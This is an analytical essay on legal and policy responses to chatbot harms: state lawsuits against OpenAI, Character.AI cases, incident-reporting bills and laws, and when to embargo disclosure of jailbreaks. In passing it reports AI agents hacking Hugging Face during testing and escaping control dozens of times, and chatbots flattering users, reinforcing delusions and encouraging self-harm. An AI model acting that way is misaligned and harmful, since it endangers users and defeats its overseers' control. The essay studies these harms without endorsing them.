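Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and named Altman personally. In a chapter of its complaint on what the company knew, the state points out that OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The state then alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o, the later model that Adam Raine used, to get ahead of Google, cut months of safety testing to a week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more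 time.

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, a press release from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of ignoring both internal and external warnings. The complaint's chapter on what OpenAI knew is almost entirely about the company's own staff, tests and public statements. Except where its allegations concern those public statements, Florida makes them "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim direct knowledge. Many of the complaint's footnotes cite news articles or the complaints of families who sued earlier, including the Raines. The press and private plaintiffs had thus supplied much of the state's case before it had any discovery.

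On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages self-harm. They also allege that OpenAI failed to adequately disclose risks it knew about (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections.

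California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over cybersecurity incidents rather than harm to people who chat with ChatGPT, according to the attorney general's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state calls this a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public safety, and a breach of its Unfair Competition Law.

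California claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Apart from Hebert's, these cases mostly allege warnings that arose inside the company, from its staff and tests or from what users typed into the chatbot. Someone like the mother can learn little from them about what happens to an outsider's letter. They do suggest that a lawyer could argue the company knew even if she had never written one.

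### Whether pressure changed the products

Lawsuits might be worth filing even if courts never decide them, provided that companies make their products safer when sued. The timing of safety changes at Character.AI and OpenAI fits that idea fairly well.

| When | Pressure | Safety change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | In the same week, Character.AI announces a pop-up that sends users who mention self-harm to a crisis line |
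| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT users complain online about an update that flatters them | OpenAI withdraws the update within days |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue, and the press covers their case | OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI's board; the Federal Trade Commission demands information from several chatbot companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
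| October 2025 | More families have sued Character.AI, and California has just passed a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| August 2026 | Florida has sued OpenAI, and Meta settles with states over children's safety | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |

The officials involved saw a connection between the Raines' lawsuit and what OpenAI did afterward. In September 2025, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions since the family sued, as Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports. But he had unusual leverage. He and Delaware's attorney general were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan when they wrote to its board on September 5, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).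 A chatbot company that needed nothing from either state might have responded more slowly.

Timing alone can't prove that the pressure caused the changes. Chatbot companies change their products constantly, and by late 2025 somebody was suing, investigating or writing about them most weeks. If such events happened at random, at an average of two a month, the chance that at least one fell in the two weeks before any given safety change would be:

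$$1 - e^{-2 \times 14/30} \approx 0.61$$

So about three in five changes would seem to follow some kind of pressure even if the companies had ignored it. The same-day responses look less like chance, but safeguards take more than a day to design, so the plans that OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued must already have existed in some form. The company had announced break reminders three weeks earlier. The lawsuit may have sped up the work, or only the announcement. Companies may also know that a story is coming, because reporters usually ask them for comment before publishing.

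Even where pressure did matter, we can't tell from the dates which kind mattered. The Raines' lawsuit and the first news stories about it appeared on the same day. But OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 months before the Raines sued, which suggests that public complaints can be enough.

Character.AI's decision to shut minors out of its main product is the best evidence that pressure worked. A company doesn't do that lightly, and in announcing the change Character.AI acknowledged questions that others had raised about how teenagers should use the technology. But the decision came a year after Garcia sued, and by then other families, regulators and lawmakers had joined in. It is hard to credit her lawsuit alone, though the later suits might not have come without it. After the settlement, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's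 "decisive steps", but the statement isn't neutral evidence because the two sides had just agreed on terms.

A quick change may also be weak. Florida alleges that OpenAI's parental controls do nothing unless a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's, and that even then the company alerts parents only in "limited situations". If that is right, the controls would not protect a teenager who hides her chatbot use from her parents. To judge whether pressure made children safer, one would need to know how often the chatbots encouraged self-harm before and after each change. The companies could measure that from their own logs, and a court could order them to hand over the results.

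### Delay, missing plaintiffs and secrecy

The first objection is that courts are slow. Garcia's case took more than fourteen months to end without a trial, and another child using the same chatbot could have been harmed during that time. Models also change faster than courts work. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had heard what it wrote to Adam Raine. People who favor lawsuits reply that a lawsuit gives warning and applies pressure from the day it is filed, and that a judge can order a dangerous practice to stop while the case continues. They might add, correctly, that a complaint is also a report to the developer, often a detailed one. But it goes first to the company's lawyers, whose job is to defend the product.

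A company can also win, especially by disputing that it caused the harm or knew about the danger. A woman sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. If courts accept arguments like this, families will recover damages less often, and companies can expect to pay less for carelessness.

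Private lawsuits also reach only some harms. A negligence claim requires an actual injury, so if the mother had found the chats before her daughter acted on them, she might have had nothing to sue over, even though the chatbot would have been just as dangerous. Private suits are also poorly suited to a harm that affects each of a million users only slightly, because few people will hire a lawyer over it. A class action, which combines many small claims, can sometimes help.

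Attorneys general can deal with much of this. Florida is suing under a law that can treat a business practice as unfair if it offends public policy and either is unscrupulous or substantially injures consumers. The state doesn't have to build its case around one child. Its complaint also claims that heavy use of ChatGPT weakens people's thinking, a harm no family is likely to sue over. California has sued over what OpenAI's agents did in tests. The sums can also be large. The eight states sued two months after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

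But attorneys general choose their cases, and most are elected politicians. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight in the October suits are Republicans. All eight sued the best-known chatbot company. The maker of a small companion app might never attract their attention, whatever the mother sends them.

Secrecy is the most serious objection, because it undercuts the claim that lawsuits warn people. The Goodyear G159 tire shows how long confidential settlements and sealed records can hide a danger. Goodyear, which made the tire from 1996 to 2003, designed it for delivery trucks but sold it for motorhomes. Some of the tires failed at highway speed, and families sued. Goodyear turned over internal records in some of these cases, but court orders and settlements kept other drivers and the federal safety regulator from seeing them.

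One family, the Haegers, spent years in litigation after their motorhome left the road and overturned. They asked Goodyear for its test results on the tire, got only some of them and settled. Months later their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had disclosed other tests in a different lawsuit, showing that the G159 ran unusually hot between 55 and 65 miles an hour. A federal judge found that Goodyear and its lawyers had acted in bad faith by holding these results back. (The Supreme Court later told the lower court to recalculate what the company owed in legal fees, without disturbing that finding.)

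The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation into Goodyear's G159 tire in December 2017, after a judge had ordered the release of sealed Goodyear data. In 2022, nineteen years after it made the last G159, Goodyear recalled about 173,000 of them. The regulator linked the tire's failures to eight deaths and 69 injuries between 1998 and 2015. Goodyear maintained that the tire was not defective and blamed owners who overloaded or underinflated it. Nobody knows how many of those deaths and injuries an earlier recall would have prevented, but few of the tires were still on the road by 2022, so most of the benefit of a recall had been lost.

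Defenders of lawsuits would blame this harm on the sealing rather than the lawsuit. Discovery got the heat tests out of Goodyear's files, and a driver who had written privately to the company would have warned nobody else. Lawmakers can also restrict the secrecy. Since 1990, Florida has barred its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, and has made private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Chatbot cases may be somewhat harder to keep secret than tire cases, because the plaintiff often has the chats and can quote them in a public complaint before any settlement talks begin. Garcia did so, and her settlement could not make those pages private again. But a settlement can still keep the company's internal tests and other families' complaints hidden.

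The mother could tell her lawyer at the start that she won't agree to keep quiet about what the chatbot did. The company would then probably offer her less, because her silence is part of what it pays for, and a parent with treatment bills may not be able to refuse the larger sum.

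## The case for a protected report to a public body

A court can make a company hand over only the records it has. If the companion app's maker never investigated why its chatbot encouraged a child to hurt herself, the mother's lawyer will find no explanation in its files, and its engineers won't have one either. People who favor protected reports to a public body believe that fear of lawsuits makes companies less likely to investigate.

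### How lawsuits can discourage knowledge

Their argument goes step by step:

1. A company that investigates a harm produces a written record of what happened, why, and how often.
2. Injured people who sue can obtain that record in discovery and use it to prove that the company knew of the danger.
3. Companies that expect this investigate less, or write less down.
4. Their own engineers, other developers and the public then lose the knowledge.
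5. Reports should therefore go to a public body, and courts should not be able to use them as evidence.

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, makes most of this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Careful testing can help a company in court, because it is evidence of reasonable care. But the test records may also help a plaintiff prove causation, and if they show that the company knew of the risk, they can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concedes that companies would have reasons to avoid bad news even if nobody could sue them, since it drives away customers, but lawsuits strengthen those reasons.

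One of his examples concerns how a company releases a model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what people do with it, and the victim of a cyberattack may be able to trace the attack back to that model. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the victim will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier kind of release. (A company that chose it without good reason might be negligent for that alone, which pushes the other way.)

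Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI than elsewhere. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products answer to regulators who can demand test results, while AI developers in the United States mostly don't. A few companies also have most of the expertise needed to understand the risks, so if they avoid looking for those risks, there may be nobody else to do it.

But he does not go on to argue that reports should be kept out of court. He suggests instead that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit over a harm it failed to look for or disclose. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and let independent experts check that they do.

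Some simple algebra helps to compare the two remedies. Suppose a company is deciding whether to write up an incident. The write-up costs *c* in staff time and saves the company *B* by preventing later claims. There is a probability *p* that a plaintiff will obtain it and use it to win extra damages *D*. A company that cares only about money writes it up if

$$B - c > pD$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a write-up costs the company $20,000 and saves it $200,000, but has a 5 percent chance of adding $10 million to a verdict. The net saving is $180,000 and the expected legal cost is $500,000, so the company writes nothing, even if the analysis would have been worth millions to other developers' users. Evidentiary protection removes the expected legal cost, so the company writes the report.

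Ramakrishnan's extra damages work on the left side. If a company that stays silent has a probability *q* of losing a lawsuit later and paying a penalty *M* for its silence, it writes the report if

$$B - c + qM > pD$$

A 10 percent chance of a $4 million penalty adds $400,000 to the left side, bringing it to $580,000, so the company again writes the report. This time the victim can use it in court. But *q* may be tiny, because a family that never learns the chatbot was at fault won't sue. The penalty works best for harms that victims can recognize on their own, such as the one in the mother's case.

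### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, came to a similar conclusion from experience. He had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records to a shared collection. Eight years after he began the work, he reported in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this hadn't happened as he hoped. He blames liability, because a catalog of incidents is a catalog of harms, and a plaintiff needs a harm to sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand similar suits were pending.

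He adds that many companies keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This might well get the companion chatbot fixed, but the analysis would stay inside one company, and a competitor whose chatbot had the same fault would learn nothing from it.

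McGregor advises governments to build the institutions around security incidents first and extend them to other kinds of harm later. Governments already run catalogs of software flaws, and most people accept that these help companies as well as the public. A government catalog of harms would increase the liability of powerful companies, which would fight it. Starting with security is politically sensible, but it repeats the gap in many bug bounties, and it might be years before the catalog includes the conversation that hurt the girl.

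Neither author counts the investigations that companies have abandoned for fear of lawsuits, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since an investigation that never happened leaves no record. There is some evidence against this deterrent effect, because AI companies still produce records that hurt them in court, including the flags on Adam Raine's messages that his parents cite against OpenAI. But software generated those flags automatically as part of running the product, and a company can need such logs every day while still avoiding a written investigation into why the model continued the conversation.

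### What aviation and medicine tried

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

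A pilot who has, say, descended too early sends NASA a form. NASA's analysts read it, remove anything that identifies the pilot, and send back a stamped strip from the form as proof of filing. They add many of the anonymous reports to a public database and alert the FAA or the industry to urgent dangers. The FAA has bound itself by regulation not to use the reports to punish anyone. If it finds out about the mistake in some other way, it can still rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

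- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no accident or crime, and no lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

This protection is narrower than people who cite aviation as a model for AI often acknowledge. It shields an individual from a regulator but gives an airline no defense against an injured passenger's claim. It also excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached. The daughter's injury resembles the excluded events, but if her mother had found the chats before the daughter acted on them, that discovery would have resembled the incidents NASA collects.

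After a crash, a different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. Federal law forbids anyone to use the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings, and families regularly sue airlines and manufacturers. Flying became very safe while injured passengers kept their right to sue. This shows that candid reports and lawsuits can coexist, though it doesn't prove that the reporting system made flying safe, since engines, radar and training improved over the same decades.

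Medicine has gone further in protecting institutions. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, which collects such analyses from many hospitals and advises them. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analysis or use it in court, with a narrow exception for criminal cases. They can still get the patient's medical records, because the privilege doesn't cover documents that exist for other reasons.

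The results are encouraging but modest. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent harm, though this was the hospitals' own assessment. An earlier report by the same office suggests that fear of lawsuits is only part of the problem. It found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients during hospital stays in October 2008. Staff had often failed to recognize an event as reportable. Errors that nobody notices go unreported even with legal protection, and a developer that cannot see harm in its chat logs would have the same difficulty.

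Hospitals and patients have also fought over which documents the privilege covers. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the privilege to withhold error reports that state law already required it to keep. So a company can't be sure that its analysis will stay protected if the analysis also serves another purpose.

The University of Michigan's hospitals took a different approach. In 2001 they began telling patients about medical errors, apologizing, and offering compensation when their own investigation found that the care had been at fault. They defended care that they thought was sound. Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the program was fully running in a 2010 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*:

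| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36 percent and lawsuits by 65 percent, and the hospitals' liability costs fell too. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the program. A 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals, which did use comparison hospitals, found fewer new claims at some of the four and did not find worse liability trends at any of them.

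Michigan's experience fits poorly with the argument that candor requires protection. The hospitals admitted mistakes directly to the people most likely to sue, and fewer of them sued. State law did protect the hospitals' internal reviews, which gave the staff who investigated some protection. But patients also got an explanation and, where the hospital was at fault, money. To follow Michigan's example, an AI company would have to do the same for injured families, and a reporting law that only seals documents would not give them an explanation or money.

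### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on June 25, 2026. He called it an early-warning mechanism, according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS relayed. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no step beyond its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, but the bill comes close to what supporters of protected reporting want.

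The secretary of commerce would have 180 days to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceives its evaluators or gains unauthorized access to other systems. They would also have to report stolen weights, dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons-making, and models that greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety. Near misses would count if only luck prevented a serious risk. A chatbot that encourages a child to hurt herself isn't on the list, though the secretary could add other events related to serious harm to public safety.

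A developer would have to report such an event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred, and sooner if the danger is imminent or continuing. It could send an incomplete report and add to it later. The secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for a violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. An outside researcher could start the seven days by showing a developer convincing evidence that its model deceives evaluators, because the developer would then find it hard to deny that it knew.

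Nobody could use the report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it, or obtain it in discovery. The same protection would cover communications and material that the developer created "for the sole purpose" of preparing the report. But engineers who investigate a failure usually want to fix it as well as report it, and the word "sole" would exclude a memo written for both purposes. Because the bill would leave that investigation unprotected, a cautious company might still avoid writing the memo, or might have its lawyers write a separate account for the government that its engineers never use.

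Federal, state and local governments could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. They could use it to respond to a danger, and the Commerce Department could use it to punish a developer for breaking the reporting rules. The line between responding to a danger and regulating is unclear. If an agency learned from a report that a model was unsafe and ordered the developer to withdraw it, the developer could argue that the order was prohibited regulation, while the agency defended it as a response to a danger.

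**The exception for independent facts.** The developer would remain liable for the underlying event if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently of the report. Suppose the bill had been law in July 2026 and OpenAI had reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the Commerce Department. California could not have used the report in the suit it later filed, but it could have asked Hugging Face for its server logs and OpenAI for test logs that existed before the report. It could not have obtained a memo that OpenAI's staff had written only for the Commerce Department to explain why the safeguards had failed.

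The protections in Moran's bill are broader than the ones in aviation and medicine. NASA's system excludes accidents and crimes, and the hospital privilege makes an exception for criminal cases. The bill would keep reports out of criminal trials too, even if the reported event had killed people.

The bill also does less to spread knowledge than the schemes it is modeled on. The secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. The reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws. The secretary would not have to publish even an anonymous summary or to warn other developers. In 1974 United did not warn TWA, and Moran's bill would not require anyone to pass on an equivalent warning.

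It also wouldn't protect outsiders. It keeps a developer's report from being used against the developer, but gives no safe harbor to a researcher who broke a company's terms of service to find a flaw, and no confidentiality to a parent. The mother has little use for evidentiary protection anyway, because she isn't afraid of her report being used against her and would probably like a court to see it. She might want a promise that her daughter's name will stay private and that someone will read what she sends.

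### Reporting laws in force and on the way

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and lets the public report. The mother could in principle use the portal described earlier, although one child's injury falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the statute's text, available from Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave her report unread.

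A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours when the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). The statute's reporting section does not bar the use of reports in court. The state would refuse a journalist's request for a report, but a plaintiff's lawyer could ask the company for its own copy in discovery.

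The definition has proved too narrow even for the dangers the law was meant to address. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked in August for the law to be expanded. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

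A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and argues that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Someone must also read that information, and the state's own expert group warned in 2025 that governments might lack the staff to monitor such reports and that "adverse event" is hard to define, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

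New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Families will not be able to sue under the Illinois law because it has no private right of action (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), but the law does protect employees who report risks. They will have a state hotline and an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, whereas New York's law has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

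In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident includes death or serious harm to one person's health, so the injury to the mother's daughter might qualify, though the American laws would not cover it. But the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for instance in hiring or medical devices, so a companion chatbot would probably not qualify. The EU has also postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty could apply to the developer of the model behind the mother's app.

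A second bill in Congress takes almost the opposite approach to Moran's. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on June 18 with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which she offered soon afterwards, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary program and set up a national database of AI flaws. Its definition of a flaw requires neither malicious intent nor harm, and would cover a chatbot that breaks its maker's policy by encouraging self-harm. NIST would also work with companies, academics and civil society groups on norms for when to publish. The text offers nobody legal protection. If McGregor is right about why companies hold back reports, they will hold them back from this database too,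 and outsiders will supply most of its contents.

| Scheme | Who reports | Deadline | Rule keeping reports out of court | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Designated developers | 7 days | Yes | Federal bill |
| H.R. 9333 | Volunteers, under procedures NIST would develop | None | No | Federal bill |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No | In force |
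| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, less for deaths and some other cases | No | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |

The three enacted laws in the table all require reports without sealing them from the courts. Their legislators evidently thought that a legal duty to report, backed by fines, could overcome a company's reluctance without a promise of protection. It's too early to know whether they were right. California's public summaries will contain only anonymous totals, which won't show how many incidents companies failed to report or chose not to investigate.

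### Protecting a report and protecting a company

Evidentiary protection is different from immunity from suit. It removes one document from the case, and an injured person can still win with other evidence, whereas immunity ends the case however good the evidence is. If the mother had the chats, an engineer's testimony and a signed confession from the chief executive, she could win if the report were protected, but not if the company were immune.

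An Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows what immunity would look like in AI. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary, *SB3444*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are disasters, such as the death or serious injury of a hundred people, so the bill would not have affected the mother's claim. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia (2026), *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee in May 2026, and it has not become law.

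SB 3444 is a poor bargain for victims, though supporters could say that it also encourages openness, because a company has to publish documents to earn the immunity. A developer could publish a reasonable protocol, carelessly fail to follow it, and owe nothing to the people it injured, since carelessness is neither intentional nor reckless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had already urged legislatures to be careful before letting compliance with regulations shield developers from lawsuits. Regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence, and lawsuits give companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

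People who support protected reports needn't support immunity, and the case for protected reports is stronger without immunity. A company that expects to pay damages for its failures has a reason to learn about them. An immune company would have less to fear from writing a report, but also less reason to act on its findings.

### What victims would lose

Critics object that even the narrower protection hides what injured people need. How much it hides depends on what they have to prove.

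The mother already has the chats, so she can show what the chatbot wrote. Her lawyer can establish from the app itself that it had no age check. Earlier complaints from other parents existed before any report to the government, and under a rule like Moran's they would remain open to discovery. It would be harder to prove what the company's leaders knew, and punitive damages may depend on that. The best proof might be an internal analysis that reached the chief executive, but she couldn't use it if the company had written it only for the government. Evidentiary protection would therefore probably have little effect on her compensation but could greatly reduce her punitive damages.

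Other victims have less evidence. Someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected may have no transcript and may not know that a model was involved. The exception for independent facts is little help to someone who doesn't know there are facts to look for. Publishing anonymous reports, as NASA does, would help, because a lawyer who read that some lending models reject applicants for a bad reason would know what to ask for.

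In the Goodyear case, the company's heat tests on the G159 tire were ordinary engineering records, so a rule protecting only material made solely for a report would not have kept them from the families who sued. The regulator might also have received them years earlier. But if the law had included Moran's bar on enforcement, Goodyear could have argued that the regulator could not order a recall based on the report. That bar would have been more dangerous than the evidence rule for people still driving on those tires.

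Supporters reply that victims can't lose a document that would never have existed. This is true of some documents, and the strength of the argument depends on how many. Suppose that, out of a hundred serious incidents, companies would write honest analyses of 40 without protection and 90 with it, and that victims could use all of the unprotected analyses but none of the protected ones. Protection would then give engineers 50 more analyses and take 40 away from victims. If companies would have written only five without protection, engineers would gain 85 and victims would lose five, which looks like a good trade. Nobody has measured the real numbers for AI companies, and the companies have an interest in telling legislators that they would write few analyses without protection.

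Courts could reduce victims' need for a developer's internal analysis by changing what victims have to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model malfunctions in an obvious way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The plaintiff would still have to show that the malfunction caused the injury. Under that rule, the mother's transcript might supply much of the evidence she would otherwise need from the internal analysis, and a legislature could seal the analysis with less harm to her case.

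## Does keeping a behavioral failure quiet protect anyone?

Keeping a flaw secret until the developer fixes it makes sense when attackers could exploit it, as with a bug that lets strangers read other users' chats. Secrecy is harder to justify for what the companion chatbot wrote to the mother's daughter, because nobody attacked the girl, and a stranger who read about her case in a newspaper would gain no new way to hurt other children. The mother may still want to write to the company first, since only the company can change the model, but she would need a reason other than stopping attackers to keep quiet afterwards.

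### When an embargo is worth its cost

Suppose that misuse of a flaw does harm worth *S* a day while the flaw is secret and *P* a day once it is public. Suppose also that a public warning would let people avoid harm worth *W* a day. If the fix takes equally long either way, an embargo reduces total harm when

$$P - S > W$$

The left side is the misuse that silence prevents, and the right side is the harm that a warning would have averted.

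The table applies this to two invented cases. In one, a researcher has found a way around a model's safeguards against giving weapons instructions. In the other, a chatbot reinforces the delusions of ten users a day, at an average cost of $20,000 each, and a public warning would spare one of the ten.

| Invented figures, per day | Method for getting weapons instructions | Chatbot that reinforces delusions |
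| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse while the flaw is secret (*S*) | $20,000 | $0 |
| Misuse once the flaw is public (*P*) | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Harm that a warning would avert (*W*) | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Effect of a 30-day embargo | Prevents $14.25 million of harm | Adds $570,000 of harm |

The chatbot result holds even if warnings help far fewer people than assumed. The embargo would still do more harm than good as long as a warning spared more than one in 200 affected users.

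The weapons result depends on how many attackers already have such a method, known as a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work across many kinds of harmful request. If attackers can easily find another method, hiding this one achieves little. With *S* at $497,000, the embargo would prevent $3,000 of misuse but forgo $5,000 worth of warning each day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still favor a limited embargo, and a published method would help people who lack the skill to find their own.

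Publicity may also speed up the fix, as it seems to have done for the software vendors that Arora and colleagues studied. If it cut the chatbot's repair time from thirty days to five, the harm to users would fall from $6 million to about $900,000, a far bigger gain than the warning brings by itself. The same speed-up would not justify publishing the weapons method, because five days of public misuse would cost $2.5 million, compared with $600,000 for thirty days of secret misuse.

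All of this assumes a fix is coming. Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, an embargo that waits for the fix has no natural end, so someone has to choose the end date on other grounds.

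Who may be told about a flaw during an embargo also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a finder may warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Not telling those developers delays their fixes and does nothing to stop attackers.

### Where the analogy with software bugs breaks down

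Boucher, who has reported AI failures as an outsider, would reserve secrecy for acute harms such as the theft of personal data. Boucher thinks most AI failures do diffuse harm, as bias does, and that people should discuss them in public. This rule gets many cases right, but the daughter's injury was acute and secrecy would have protected nobody. It seems better to ask whether publicizing a failure would help someone do harm.

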